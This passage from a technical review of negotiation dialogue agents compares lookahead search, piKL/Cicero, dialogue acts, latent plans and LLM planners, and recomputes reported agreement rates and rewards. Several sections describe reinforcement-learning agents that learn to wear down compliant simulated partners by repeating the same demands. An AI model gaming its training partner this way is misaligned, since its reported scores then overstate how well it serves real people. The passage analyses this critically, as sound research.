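Yarats and Lewis also tested their agents in 1,415 conversations on Mechanical Turk. Their full model averaged 7.45 points with rollouts, 6.26 with reinforcement learning and 5.42 with neither, while people averaged 6.64. They didn't test an agent that combined the two methods, and they don't report how often negotiations ended in a deal or how they scored those that failed. If failures counted as zero and three-quarters of the conversations ended in a deal, the agent with rollouts would have had to average 9.9 points per deal. So either people agreed with it much more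 often than that, or the averages cover only completed deals. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether varied drafts made people less likely to leave.

### Guessing what kind of partner it is

Lookahead can increase agreement when the partner model includes people who don't give in. Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, built a lookahead agent with this kind of partner model for price haggling in CraigslistBargain. It looks one reply ahead instead of simulating the whole conversation.

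The agent first infers the partner's personality from the conversation so far. For each move it could make, such as proposing $230, it predicts how a partner of that type would respond. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, then estimates how much reward the agent can still expect after each response. The agent chooses move a with probability

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{RL}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid a,z\big]\right)$$

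Here z is the inferred personality, s′ is the state of the negotiation after the partner's reply, and V(s′) is the estimated future reward. π_RL(a) is the probability that the agent would choose move a without lookahead. The smaller β is, the more the lookahead overrides the agent's original preferences.

Yang and colleagues tested the agent on seven types of simulated partner, ranging from a cooperative one that gradually lowers its demands to an aggressive one that holds its price until the end. One version of the agent learned to name the partner's type from labelled examples. Another learned to predict replies from the conversation, without labels. The table shows the agreement rates for both versions.

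| Agent | Cooperative partners | Competitive partners | All seven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced, no lookahead | 57% | 42% | 47% |
| Lookahead without personality labels | 76% | 34% | 48% |
| Lookahead with personality labels | 88% | 44% | 56% |

Lookahead with labels raised agreement by 9 percentage points across all partners, and it also raised the agent's average score, counting failures as zero. The agent adjusted its price to the partner, whereas a hard bargainer, as defined earlier, would have held to the same demand. In two printed negotiations over goods listed at $50, where the buyer's target was $38, the agent paid a cooperative seller $43 and a competitive one $48.

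The results depend heavily on the partner model. In the version without labels, the agreement rate with competitive partners fell from 42% to 34%. With about 620 conversations per type, that drop is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2-point rise in the version with labels is too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain in agreement came from partners who were willing to compromise anyway.

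Unlike in the 2017 rollouts, the partners in this setup could reject an offer or quit, the reward included a penalty for failing to agree, and the agent knew that tough partners existed. Yang and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so the personality model may not explain all of the improvement. The test partners also came from the same seven types that the agent had trained with, and none were people, who don't fall neatly into seven types. After six of the partner's turns, the agent identified the type correctly 69% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, but its accuracy averaged only 44% over all turns.

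### Staying close to human play

Another approach keeps the search but penalises choices that people would rarely make. Researchers developed it for several games, including Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances and then reveal their moves at the same time. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used a version of the game without conversation. Their method, piKL, has each player maximise

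$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where π_i gives the probabilities of player i's moves, π_{−i} gives everyone else's, and u_i is the player's expected score. The anchor τ_i is a model that imitates people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is the KL penalty from language-model training, applied while the agent is choosing a move.

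If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best strategy again multiplies each move's human probability by e^{u/λ}. Suppose people facing the earlier choice between a sure 6 points and a demand for 9 that looks worth 7.2 would make the demand 20% of the time. With λ at 5, the agent makes it 24% of the time. With λ at 1, that rises to 45%, and with λ at 0.1 the agent almost always makes the demand. The penalty limits how far the agent acts on the mistaken estimate of 7.2 but doesn't correct the estimate.

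The method also changes the simulated opponents, which may matter more for negotiation. piKL's search models the other players as pursuing their own score while staying close to human habits, whereas the simulated partner of 2017 only copied the habits. Copying alone tends to produce weak players. In chess, Go and Diplomacy, imitation models do worse than the people they copy, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

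Jacob and colleagues searched one turn ahead over up to 30 likely moves per player. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, their agent predicted people's moves about as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much as that model. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Its lead in score was less certain in games against a mixed group of programs, where it took 32.9% of the points and unpenalised search took 31.3%, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. These games had no human players.

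The evidence from people comes from Cicero, which also negotiated in English (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Cicero inferred the other players' intentions from their messages, planned its moves with a version of piKL, and wrote messages to support the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average. An agent can therefore use search and still negotiate with people well enough to win. But a Diplomacy player who turns down an alliance stays in the game, so the league score doesn't measure how often people refused Cicero's proposals.

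### Planning with language models

Language models have made simulated partners much more fluent, and researchers have returned to rollouts. Liu and colleagues had models play repeated negotiations over a price or an exchange of resources. Before each move, the agent devises five strategies, writes a message for each, and simulates the rest of the negotiation with another language model as the opponent. That model reads the earlier games and imitates the real opponent's behavior in them.

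When the opponent model is uncertain, it is instructed to predict a reply that favours the agent. Similar optimism made the 2017 agents overconfident, but here it is meant to make the agent try ambitious demands and learn which ones fail, so that its opponent model is more accurate in the next game. Liu and colleagues found that the simulations became more accurate as the games went on. In a single negotiation with a stranger, the agent has no next game in which to use what it learned.

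Claude, Qwen and Llama models all earned more with the method than without it, and varied drafts usually helped, as they had in 2018. For a Qwen buyer, the gain over the unaided model was 10.0 on the experiment's normalised scale when the drafts used deliberately different strategies, and 1.6 when they were drawn independently. The main results are average rewards that count a failed sale as zero, so a demand that lost too many deals would lower the score. However, the averages don't show whether a lower score came from fewer deals or worse terms.

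*STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) trains a language model to buy in CraigslistBargain, with GPT-4o-mini as the seller. During training, lookahead search simulates several endings for each possible reply and rewards the reply in proportion to how many are deals within the buyer's budget. A buyer trained this way has less reason to hold out for a slightly lower price than one rewarded for every dollar saved. But the reward depends on when GPT-4o-mini walks away, and a person may walk away at a different point.

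Language models may rarely walk away from negotiations with each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment on supply contracts with private information, they reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. That rate alone doesn't show that they concede too easily, since perfectly rational negotiators, the theoretical benchmark, agreed every time.

The clearest recent measurement of how many deals are lost to search comes from *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026). The study ran nine kinds of negotiating program in a simulated freight market, where carriers and shippers bargain over the price of a delivery by exchanging only prices. The search-based carrier makes 24 guesses at the shipper's highest acceptable price and compares seven possible offers against them, without simulating the rest of the negotiation. The table compares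 this carrier with one that follows a simple rule for making concessions.

| Market | Search: share matched | Search: average margin | Simple rule: share matched | Simple rule: average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 69% | $71 | 93% | −$46 |
| Few carriers | 82% | $115 | 93% | −$19 |
| Few shippers | 23% | $31 | 94% | −$62 |

Margins are relative to the route's reference price, and a carrier without a match scores zero. Carriers using search got fewer matches in every market but earned more. Similarly, the 2017 agent with rollouts closed fewer deals than the imitation model but scored higher. A shipper could agree on a price with one carrier and then be matched with a cheaper one, so the match rate isn't quite an agreement rate. In the balanced market, shippers that used the same search method to choose what to pay got a match 79% of the time, compared with 82% for those using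 the simple rule.

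## Choosing the move before the sentence with dialogue acts

Yang and colleagues' lookahead agent chose between moves, such as proposing $230, rather than between sentences. In 2018, He He and colleagues had built agents that work this way, hoping to stop reinforcement learning from ruining the language. Their agents first pick a dialogue act, a short symbolic description of a move such as propose(price=150), and then find words to express it.

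### One turn of haggling

Take the ten-year-old television listed at $275. The buyer says that 275 is a little high for a set that old, asks whether the seller can come down, and suggests 150. If an agent plays the seller, it produces its reply in three steps:

1. The parser turns the buyer's message into a dialogue act. It looks for prices and keywords, checks them against an ordered list of hand-written rules, and applies the first rule that fits. The word "not" signals disagreement, for example, and a repeat of the previous price signals insistence. Here, the result is propose(150). To avoid reading the television's age as an offer, the parser counts a number without a dollar sign as a price only if the words on either side of it also appear next to prices in the training data.
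2. The manager chooses the act to reply with. It is a small recurrent network that reads the acts so far but not the words. Prices reach it on a scale where 1 is the agent's target and 0 is its limit. For this seller, $275 is 1 and $192.50 is 0, so the buyer's $150 comes out at about −0.52. If the manager chooses a counter-offer at 0.64, that means about $245, which is what the human seller asked for in the recorded dialogue.
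3. The generator finds a sentence. It has a database of messages that people wrote, each stored with the message it answered and with blanks in place of the prices. It keeps the entries in which a counter-offer answered a proposal and ranks them by how closely the earlier message resembles the buyer's. It then picks one of the best matches at random, favouring common sequences of words, and fills in the price. The reply might be "How about $245?"

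The acts omit much of what people say. The human seller also offered free delivery, but the act is only counter(245). In another negotiation over the same television, shown on Stanford NLP's *CoCoA Collaborative Communicating Agents* page, the buyer agrees to pay $260 if the seller adds a couple of movies. That message contains the word "deal" and no price, so the rules would label it as agreement and omit the movies. The generator can still match its wording to the buyer's message, but the manager sets its price without access to what the buyer said about the television's age.

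### Why the wording survives

The manager first learns to imitate the acts in human dialogues. For haggling, He and colleagues then trained it in 5,000 simulated conversations against a frozen imitation model. The update rule is the same as for words, but it changes only the manager's parameters, and each action is a piece of a dialogue act, such as "counter" or the price that follows it. A high score can make a counter-offer of $245 more likely, but not "i hat hat", because the generator doesn't change during training and only sends sentences that people wrote.

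This gives less protection against repetition. The manager can still choose the same act every turn, although the generator may word it differently each time. In He and colleagues' example, a buyer agent asks how old a fitness tracker is and whether it works, then asks three times, in different words, to buy it for $36. The seller, who started at $60, says $50 is the lowest possible price. The agent enters a formal offer of $36 anyway, and the negotiation ends in a rejection. Every sentence makes sense, whereas the word-level agent with the same reward called the tracker "in good condition condition".

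Dialogue acts also made the agents firmer before any reinforcement learning. The word-level imitation model agreed quickly because phrases such as "deal" are so common in human negotiations. Choosing an act first can reduce this bias. In the earlier example, squaring the word probabilities raised agreement from 40% to 73% because the counter-offers were split between six wordings. If those wordings count as one act with a probability of 60%, squaring the act probabilities lowers agreement to 31%. He and colleagues don't describe squaring probabilities, so the example only illustrates how acts could help.

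### What people thought of the agents

He and colleagues paired Mechanical Turk workers at random with one of nine agents or with another worker. In the table, a "reinforced" agent is one trained to get a good price or many points for itself. Workers rated the human-likeness of their partner's behaviour out of 5.

| Agent | Haggling: human-likeness | Haggling: agreement | Books and hats: human-likeness | Books and hats: agreement |
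|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 91% | 4.6 | 78% |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | 3.8 | 70% |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 84% | 3.2 | 67% |
| Reinforced, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.7 | 33% |
| Reinforced, acts | 2.8 | 22% | 2.8 | 38% |
| Acts with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 75% | 4.2 | 72% |

Dialogue acts prevented most of the loss in human-likeness. Reinforcement learning lowered the word-level agents' ratings by 1.3 points in haggling and 2.1 in the books-and-hats game, but the act-based agents' ratings by only 0.5 and 0.4. The ratings cover conduct as well as language, and the act-based agents drew on the same sentences before and after training, so their drop probably came from how they bargained.

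Dialogue acts didn't stop people from leaving without a deal. Reinforcement learning cut the act-based agent's agreement rate from 84% to 22% in haggling and from 67% to 38% in the books-and-hats game. He et al. found that the agent had learned to insist on its offer, which frustrated many people. They attribute this to its training partner, which often gave in after a few turns of insistence.

The reinforced act-based agent agreed less often than the reinforced word-level agent in haggling, but more often in the books-and-hats game. He et al. don't report how many conversations each agent had. With 100 each, chance could plausibly explain either difference, so the results don't show that acts made reinforced agents more or less stubborn. The fall from 84% to 22% would be unlikely to occur by chance even with 30 conversations per agent.

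The word-level agents in the books-and-hats game were also at a disadvantage because He and colleagues, to keep the comparison even, trained them without mixing in imitation updates and tested them without rollouts. Their rating of 1.7 therefore doesn't show how the 2017 agents would have done with both. The 2017 agent trained with imitation updates reached agreement with people 67% of the time, twice as often as the word-level agent He and colleagues tested.

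### Measured by its own reward

The haggling reward is 1 for a deal at the agent's own target, 0 for a deal at the midpoint and −1 for no deal. Both haggling agents trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1.00 with people, although most of their negotiations failed.

That average must cover completed deals only. The act-based agent failed in 78% of its negotiations, so if each failure counted as −1, it would have needed to average 8.1 in the rest to reach that figure. In the television sale, that would mean a price of about −$100, with the seller paying the buyer. Even if failures counted as zero, a buyer would have had to get the television for about $47. An agent that insists on its target until the other side accepts or leaves would average 1.00 in its completed deals.

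The fairness scores in the same results also suggest that the average utilities exclude failed negotiations. Each score is −2 times the absolute value of the average utility, as expected when one side's gain is the other's loss. That relation would not hold if the averages included failures, because both sides score −1 when they fail to agree.

If a is the agreement rate and u is the average score in completed deals, the agent's average training reward with people is

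$$a\,u-(1-a)$$

The last column below applies this formula to He and colleagues' figures. Their paper doesn't report these values.

| Haggling agent | Agreement | Average score in completed deals | Average reward (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with hand-written rules | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Imitation, acts | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| People | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Reinforced, words | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
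| Imitation, words | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Reinforced, acts | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |

After reinforcement learning, the act-based agent did far worse on the reward it was trained to raise. If it still got its full target in every deal, it would have needed to reach agreement 46% of the time to match the agent with hand-written rules. The reward had always included a penalty for failing to agree, but a penalty can discourage an agent from insisting only if insisting makes negotiations with its training partner fail.

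In a deal, one side's gain is the other's loss, and both sides lose a point if they fail to agree, so two players can't both average more than zero. The negative values therefore aren't all signs of bad bargaining. The score of −0.07 for people apparently comes from only one player in each pair, because the two players' scores in a deal would cancel out. If both players were counted, people would average −0.09, about the same as the agent with rules.

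At word level, reinforcement learning raised the average reward slightly, from −0.49 to −0.38. The word-level imitation model had conceded so much that the reinforcement-learning agent scored higher even though it lost more than two-thirds of its deals.

In the books-and-hats game, reinforcement learning lowered the act-based agent's average score from 5.2 to 3.3 and its partners' from 5.0 to 2.3. These averages appear to count failed negotiations as zero, because otherwise the agent and its partners would have shared 5.6 points per deal, less than half of what the 2017 agents and people shared. If so, dividing by the agreement rates gives the agent 7.8 points per deal before training and 8.7 after, so it won better deals but too few of them to raise its overall score.

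### Splitting the difference

The haggling agent with the highest calculated reward learned its sequence of moves from people, and a person wrote its pricing rule. The agent predicts what kind of act should come next, then sets any counter-offer halfway between the two sides' current proposals. If the buyer is at $150 and the seller is at $245, a buyer agent would next offer $197.50.

The rule makes the agent concede something in every counter-offer. He and colleagues chose it because they thought a small compromise was better than sticking to a single price. The agent also benefits when its partner has conceded, since the midpoint then moves in the agent's favour.

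But the rule is easy to exploit. If the seller never moved from $275, a buyer agent starting at $150 would offer $212.50, then $243.75, then about $259, covering seven-eighths of the gap in three steps. The agent also accepts any formal offer no worse than its limit, which for a buyer is the full listing price, so a seller who knew this could enter $275 at once and get it. The average of 0.23 came from people who had no reason to know the rule, and it might not last in a market where they could learn it.

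The version for the books-and-hats game pays more attention to the partner by keeping an estimate of the partner's values. When the two sides disagree, it gives up the item that is worth least to it relative to the partner and asks in return for something it estimates is worth nothing to the partner. This agent and its partners each averaged 5.2 points. The imitation model with acts also averaged 5.2, so the rules didn't raise the agent's own score. They did help its partners a little, and people rated the agent a full point higher for human-likeness.

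### Stubbornness without sentences

In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) had agents divide books, hats and balls without using sentences. The agents had only five dialogue acts (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end). Reinforcement learning against a frozen imitation model still produced agents that kept repeating the same unfair proposals to their partners.

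Kwon and colleagues repeated the training with 20 random seeds and tested the agents against a different imitation model, trained on more varied human dialogues. Of the training methods compared, plain reinforcement learning gave agents the largest points lead over their partner, but the lowest agreement rate and the smallest share of Pareto-optimal deals. Agents trained this way also lost deals in a test with 101 people. A breakdown in language can't have caused their stubbornness, because they were trained to choose dialogue acts rather than words.

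The training partner in this experiment was probably even more compliant than usual, because Kwon and colleagues deliberately built it from repetitive dialogues that contained far more agreement than the full collection. The result is therefore good evidence that dialogue acts alone don't prevent stubbornness, but it doesn't show how stubborn a typical agent becomes.

In the same experiment, imitation updates had no English to preserve, but they still changed how the agents bargained. The agents had a high agreement rate but scored poorly relative to their partner, and some became too willing to compromise. Updates meant to preserve language can therefore also pull an agent's demands back towards those in the training data.

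*Negotiation Dialogue System Using a Deep Learning-Based Parser* (Morimoto, Fujita and Watanabe, 2025) tested the haggling framework again with ten people. With a rule-based parser, the imitation agent reached a deal in about 11 of 13 conversations, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning to optimize price did so in 6 of 11. With a parser trained on labelled examples, the figures were 12 of 15 and 5 of 12. Across both parsers, the imitation agent reached a deal in 82% of conversations and the price agent in 48%. A difference this large would be unlikely to happen by chance if the conversations were independent, but they weren't quite, because the same ten people took part in all of them.

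It is less clear that hard demands caused these failures. The reinforced agent with the rule-based parser averaged −0.35 in its completed deals, so it usually accepted terms worse for it than the midpoint. Participants could also quit when they found a conversation difficult to continue, and some may have left because they were confused.

### Other rewards, other habits

He and colleagues also trained the manager with rewards for equal outcomes or for longer conversations, using the same kind of parser and generator, and the agents' habits changed with the reward. The agent rewarded for fairness aimed for the middle price. As a seller, it couldn't see the buyer's target, so it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price first. The agent rewarded for length delayed making formal offers, and when it was the buyer, 42.4% of its messages were questions, compared with 30.2% for the other agents.

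However, the training often failed to improve results when the agents negotiated with people. In haggling, the agent rewarded for length averaged 11.8 turns, compared with 14.0 for the imitation agent, and the agent rewarded for fairness got less equal outcomes than the imitation agent on the reported measure. In the books-and-hats game, training for length lengthened conversations from 7.0 turns to 11.0, but training for fairness again made outcomes less equal.

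### The cost of hand-written acts

Someone has to write the acts and the parser's rules for each kind of negotiation. Haggling requires rules for recognising prices, while dividing goods requires rules that use words such as "I" and "you" to work out who would get which items. A negotiation over salary, holidays and a starting date would need another set of both.

Morimoto and colleagues found that even in haggling, the rules labelled about a quarter of the messages in CraigslistBargain "unknown" and matched human labels only 44% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the rules, because the human labels included two new categories, for thanks and for extra information, that the rules couldn't assign. The learned parser was right about 84% of the time and left fewer than 1% of messages unknown, but seven people had to label 5,987 dialogues to train it.

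The learned parser was especially poor at recognising insistence, scoring 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked context, since it read only the current message and the one before. They also had few examples of insistence to train it on. Without this information, a manager has little chance of learning how to respond to a partner who is holding firm.

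Retrieval also limits what an agent can say. In one conversation from the 2025 experiment, an agent selling a bed for $349 answered an offer of $250 by mentioning six items and a price per chair. The sentence was grammatical enough, but a person had presumably written it to sell chairs. The agent later called $348 its last price. When the buyer then offered $300, it replied that it could do $298, which was less than the buyer had just offered.

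Morimoto and colleagues are exploring using a language model as the generator, with the chosen act in its prompt. A better generator could avoid mentioning chairs in a conversation about a bed, but it wouldn't correct the $298, because the manager chooses the price.

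## Learned plans that leave the wording alone

Hand-written dialogue acts kept reinforcement learning from changing the agents' sentences, but someone had to list the acts in advance, and an agent could neither understand nor make a move that wasn't on the list. A network can instead learn its own set of moves from recorded negotiations. Each of these moves, called a latent action, is a code that represents the content of a message before the agent chooses its words.

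### Codes that predict the reply

Yarats and Lewis wanted each code to capture what a message does to the negotiation, not how it reads. Changing "one" to "two" in an offer barely alters the sentence but can greatly alter the score. They trained their agent in three stages:

1. Learning the codes. A network reads each recorded message and gives it one of 50 codes. It then has to predict the reply and the deal from the codes alone. Codes that don't record who is asking for the hat predict badly, so training favours codes that do.
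2. Learning to write. Another network learns to turn a code and the conversation so far into the sentence that the person wrote. It never sees what the items are worth to the agent.
3. Learning to choose. A further network, which does see the values, learns to predict which code a person would use next.

Reinforcement learning then changes only the network that chooses the code. In symbols, the first stage gives message x_t the code

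$$z_t^*=\arg\max_z\; p(x_{t+1},a_t\mid z_{0:t-1},z)\;p(z\mid x_t)$$

where x_{t+1} is the reply, a_t is the deal and z_{0:t−1} are the codes of the earlier messages. A recorded conversation has a deal only at its end, so for earlier messages a_t is a forecast of what the players would agree on if they stopped there. The procedure tries all 50 codes on every message and keeps the best one. The term p(z | x_t) is the probability that the network gives each code after reading the message. Nothing in the formula rewards a code for helping to reproduce the message's own words.

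The table shows messages the finished agent wrote from three of its codes when the pile held two books, a hat and two balls.

| One message | Another from the same code | What the speaker would get |
|---|---|---|
| "i want the hat" | "i need the hat. you can have all the books and the balls" | The hat |
| "i would like the books and a ball" | An offer to give the partner the hat and one ball | Both books and a ball |
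| "i need the books and the hat" | "i can give you the balls but i need the hat and books" | Both books and the hat |

The two messages in the middle row propose the same deal, one by stating what the speaker would take and the other by stating what the speaker would give. Yarats and Lewis also built a version that skipped the separate stage for learning codes. One of its codes produced both a demand for the hat and an offer to give it away.

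The codes made the agent's language more varied even before reinforcement learning. In 1,000 conversations with an imitation model that had no codes, the agent sent 875 different messages, 60% of which didn't appear in the training data. The other model sent 751, of which 18% were new. The agent also gave short replies such as "deal" or "ok" 245 times, against 815 for the other model. But it contradicted itself within a message more often, 23 times against 11, for example by claiming the hat and then offering it.

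### Small differences with people

After reinforcement learning, the agent with codes got a human rating of 3.60 out of 5 for its language, and a word-by-word agent got 3.52. The agent with codes also scored more points, 6.26 against 6.01.

These ratings are weak evidence that the codes protected the language. Before reinforcement learning, the agent with codes was rated 3.68 and the word-by-word agent 3.56. Training lowered those ratings by 0.08 and 0.04 points. Yarats and Lewis give no confidence intervals for the ratings, and both drops may be noise. The agent with codes wrote slightly better both before and after training, but neither agent's language got much worse. Yarats and Lewis describe the word-by-word agent as highly optimised, so they may have picked a version that still wrote well.

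Tests between programs also exaggerated the benefit of the codes. When trained by imitation alone, the agent with codes averaged 6.75 points against the word-by-word model, which averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself. With people, the two averaged 5.42 and 5.30, so the lead shrank from about 1.4 points to about 0.1.

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of the coded agent's conversations with people, from 3.1 turns to 6.5, while the word-by-word agent's stayed at 4.0. Conversations between two people averaged 6.4 turns, so the coded agent may have been trading concessions more as people do. It may also have been holding out for longer. The results can't separate these explanations without agreement rates.

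Yarats and Lewis report that the reinforced agent with codes repeated a message in 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent whose reinforcement learning changed every parameter, with imitation updates mixed in. They don't say whether these dialogues were with people. The figures also cover only repeats of the same message, so an agent that said "i want the hat" and then "i need the hat" would not be counted. Counting how often an agent chose the same code twice would have been a better test of stubbornness.

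### One decision per turn

Zhao and colleagues gave their agent a much larger set of plans. Each plan consists of ten numbers from 1 to 20, which allows about ten trillion combinations. They split the probability of a message into two parts:

$$p(x\mid c)=p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid c)$$

Here c is the conversation so far, z is the plan and x is the message. One part of the network chooses a plan based on the conversation, and another turns the plan into words. Strictly, the right-hand side is the probability of choosing one particular plan and then writing x, so the full probability of x is the sum of this quantity over all plans.

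These plans have to help reproduce the message itself, unlike the 2018 codes, so they may record its wording as well as its content.

In word-level reinforcement learning, the update adds up a term for every word w_{tj} in every turn t:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{j}R_{tj}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w_{tj}\mid w_{t,<j},c_t)\Big]$$

With latent actions, there is one term per turn:

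$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}R_{t}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_t\mid c_t)\Big]$$

J is the expected score, and R is the discounted score minus a baseline. (The paper prints the second equation without the ∇ before the logarithm, presumably by mistake.) If the agent speaks T times and uses U words each time, choosing plans instead of words reduces the number of decisions from TU to T. In the 2017 human dialogues, each player wrote about 25 words over three or four turns, so credit for the final score would be divided among three or four decisions instead of about 25. Early decisions are also discounted less. With a discount of 0.95 per decision, a plan chosen three turns before the last gets 86% of the full update, while a word 23 places before the last gets 31%.

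The update does not change the part of the network that generates the words, so Zhao and colleagues used no imitation updates for this agent during reinforcement learning. They did use them for the word-level agent in the same game. The table shows how both agents performed against the same simulated partner.

| Agent | Perplexity | Overall score | Agreement rate | Different messages in 200 scenarios |
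|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, words | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Imitation, plans | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Reinforced, words | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Reinforced, plans | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The agent with plans started out worse but ended up scoring almost as much as the word-level agent, without its language collapsing into five sentences. During imitation, Zhao and colleagues added a small penalty that kept the agent from settling on a few plans. Without the penalty, its best score after reinforcement learning was only 4.23, because an agent that nearly always chooses the same plans can't learn what the others would earn.

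Perplexity still rose from 5.35 to 6.14, although the writing part hadn't changed. One likely reason is that the agent no longer preferred the plans people tend to use, which makes human messages less likely under its model even if its own English is as good as before. The agent may also have chosen combinations of numbers that never came up during imitation, so the writing part had never been trained on them. Zhao and colleagues suspect a similar problem in a version whose plans were continuous quantities, where training was unstable and often diverged.

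The booking assistant gives stronger evidence that plans keep language from degrading. The word-level assistant and the one with plans both completed about 79% of the tasks, but perplexity reached 17.11 for the word-level assistant and only 5.22 for the one with plans. The BLEU score of the assistant with plans fell from 19.1 to 12.8, while the word-level assistant lost nearly all of its score. Since both did the task equally well, the difference in language can't be explained by one having learned less.

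### The best score within a perplexity budget

Comparing only the finished agents can mislead, because a developer could stop training early and keep an agent that scores a little less but writes better. Zhao and colleagues therefore saved versions of each agent throughout training and measured the perplexity p_i and average score R_i of each version i. They then plotted

$$y(b)=\max_{i:\,p_i<b} R_i$$

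where b is the perplexity budget, the highest perplexity the developer will accept. The curve gives the best score available within that budget. With a budget of 6.5, for example, the agent with plans qualifies at 7.27 points, while the word-level agent that scored 7.61 doesn't, and the developer would have to use an earlier version that scored less. At a budget of 8.5 both qualify, and the word-level agent is slightly ahead.

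A good method's curve rises steeply on the left, where the budget is tight. The curves for the agents with plans did so in both the bargaining game and the booking task. Yarats and Lewis had found a similar result with the same kind of graph a year earlier. When they changed every parameter, high scores came only with poor language, but changing only the choice of code raised scores and kept perplexity low.

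The graph shows the maximum over many versions, so it favours versions that got lucky in the test. It doesn't measure repetition, so developers still need to count the different messages. The score also comes from the simulated partner, so an agent that made every real person walk away could still have an excellent curve.

### New words for the same demand

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agent with plans had discovered new strategies instead of exploiting a loophole in its partner. They report that it asked about preferences, requested different deals and insisted on key items. But in both negotiations they print, the agent gets its way by asking for the same things again in different words.

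In one dialogue, the pile holds two books, a hat and three balls. The agent asks for the hat and the balls. The partner refuses and says it needs the hat and the books. The agent asks again for the hat and balls, offering to leave the rest, and the partner agrees. In the other dialogue, the agent asks for the books and the ball, receives a counter-offer, asks again for the ball and the books, and gets them. The agent scores 10 points in each dialogue, and its partner scores 6.

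In the printed example, the word-level agent does much the same but says "I need the hat and ball" three times, word for word. It also scores 10.

These demands happened to be good for both sides, since in both negotiations by the agent with plans, every item went to the side that valued it more. But as with the book and the hat in 2017, an agent that asked for everything it valued would have reached the same deals.

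Dividing the scores by the agreement rates gives the agent with plans about 8.4 points per deal, up from 6.5 before reinforcement learning. The word-level agent got 8.8, so the agent with plans did nearly as well per deal against a partner that both could wear down. The 202 different messages don't show whether the agent was willing to compromise. Some of the variety must come from the scenarios, which have different numbers of items, and some may come from plans that differ only in wording.

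People might react better to a demand that changes its wording, since it at least looks like a response to what they said. Zhao's study did not test this, because its agents bargained only with the simulator. Changing the wording may not help much, because Kwon and colleagues' agents lost deals with people without writing any sentences. Choosing plans instead of words also leaves the training partner as easy to wear down as before.

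### A trained planner and a frozen speaker

Language models already write fluently, so a developer can leave the model unchanged and train a small planner to direct it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a buyer for CraigslistBargain this way in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*. Their planner picks one of 11 negotiation strategies, a table turns the choice into a plain-English instruction, and ChatGPT writes the message. Reinforcement learning changes only the planner. ChatGPT also plays the seller and judges whether the two sides have reached a deal.

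*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role in planning by having it propose four possible moves. A small network trained by reinforcement learning then estimates which move will earn the most reward. Another language model sets the reward by assessing both progress towards the goal and the partner's emotions.

Both papers measure the buyer's gain on a scale where 0 means paying the seller's target price and 1 means paying the buyer's own target. A failed negotiation counts as 0. The table's figures for DialogXpert without reinforcement learning come from a comparison in *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The last column is the average gain divided by the agreement rate.

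| Buyer | Reinforcement learning | Agreement rate | Average gain | Gain per deal (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | No | 66.5% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | 61.2% | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Rakib and colleagues, Qwen 14B | No | 87.5% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rakib and colleagues, Qwen 14B | Yes | 97.5% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Rakib and colleagues, Vicuna 13B | No | 75.6% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
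| Rakib and colleagues, Vicuna 13B | Yes | 94.2% | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Like earlier agents, Deng's buyer gets better terms after training but makes fewer deals. For the television listed at $275, its gain per deal would lower the price from $247 to about $229. Deng and colleagues regard the drop in deals as expected, because a seller is less willing to agree when the buyer presses for a lower price. But with only 188 test cases, the drop amounts to about ten deals and could be due to chance.

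Rakib's buyer closed more deals after training with either language model, and with Vicuna it gained slightly less per deal. So training a planner with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make it bargain harder. The reward for attending to the partner's emotions may explain the difference between the two systems, but they also use different models and training methods, so we can't tell from this comparison.

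These figures don't measure whether a person would have walked out. In Deng's simulation, a negotiation fails only if eight turns pass without a deal, so the seller, like the simulated partner of 2017, can't leave early. Three people compared transcripts of Deng's buyer with those of other systems and judged its messages more natural more often than the others', but they didn't bargain with it themselves. Rakib and colleagues collected human judgements only for emotional-support conversations.

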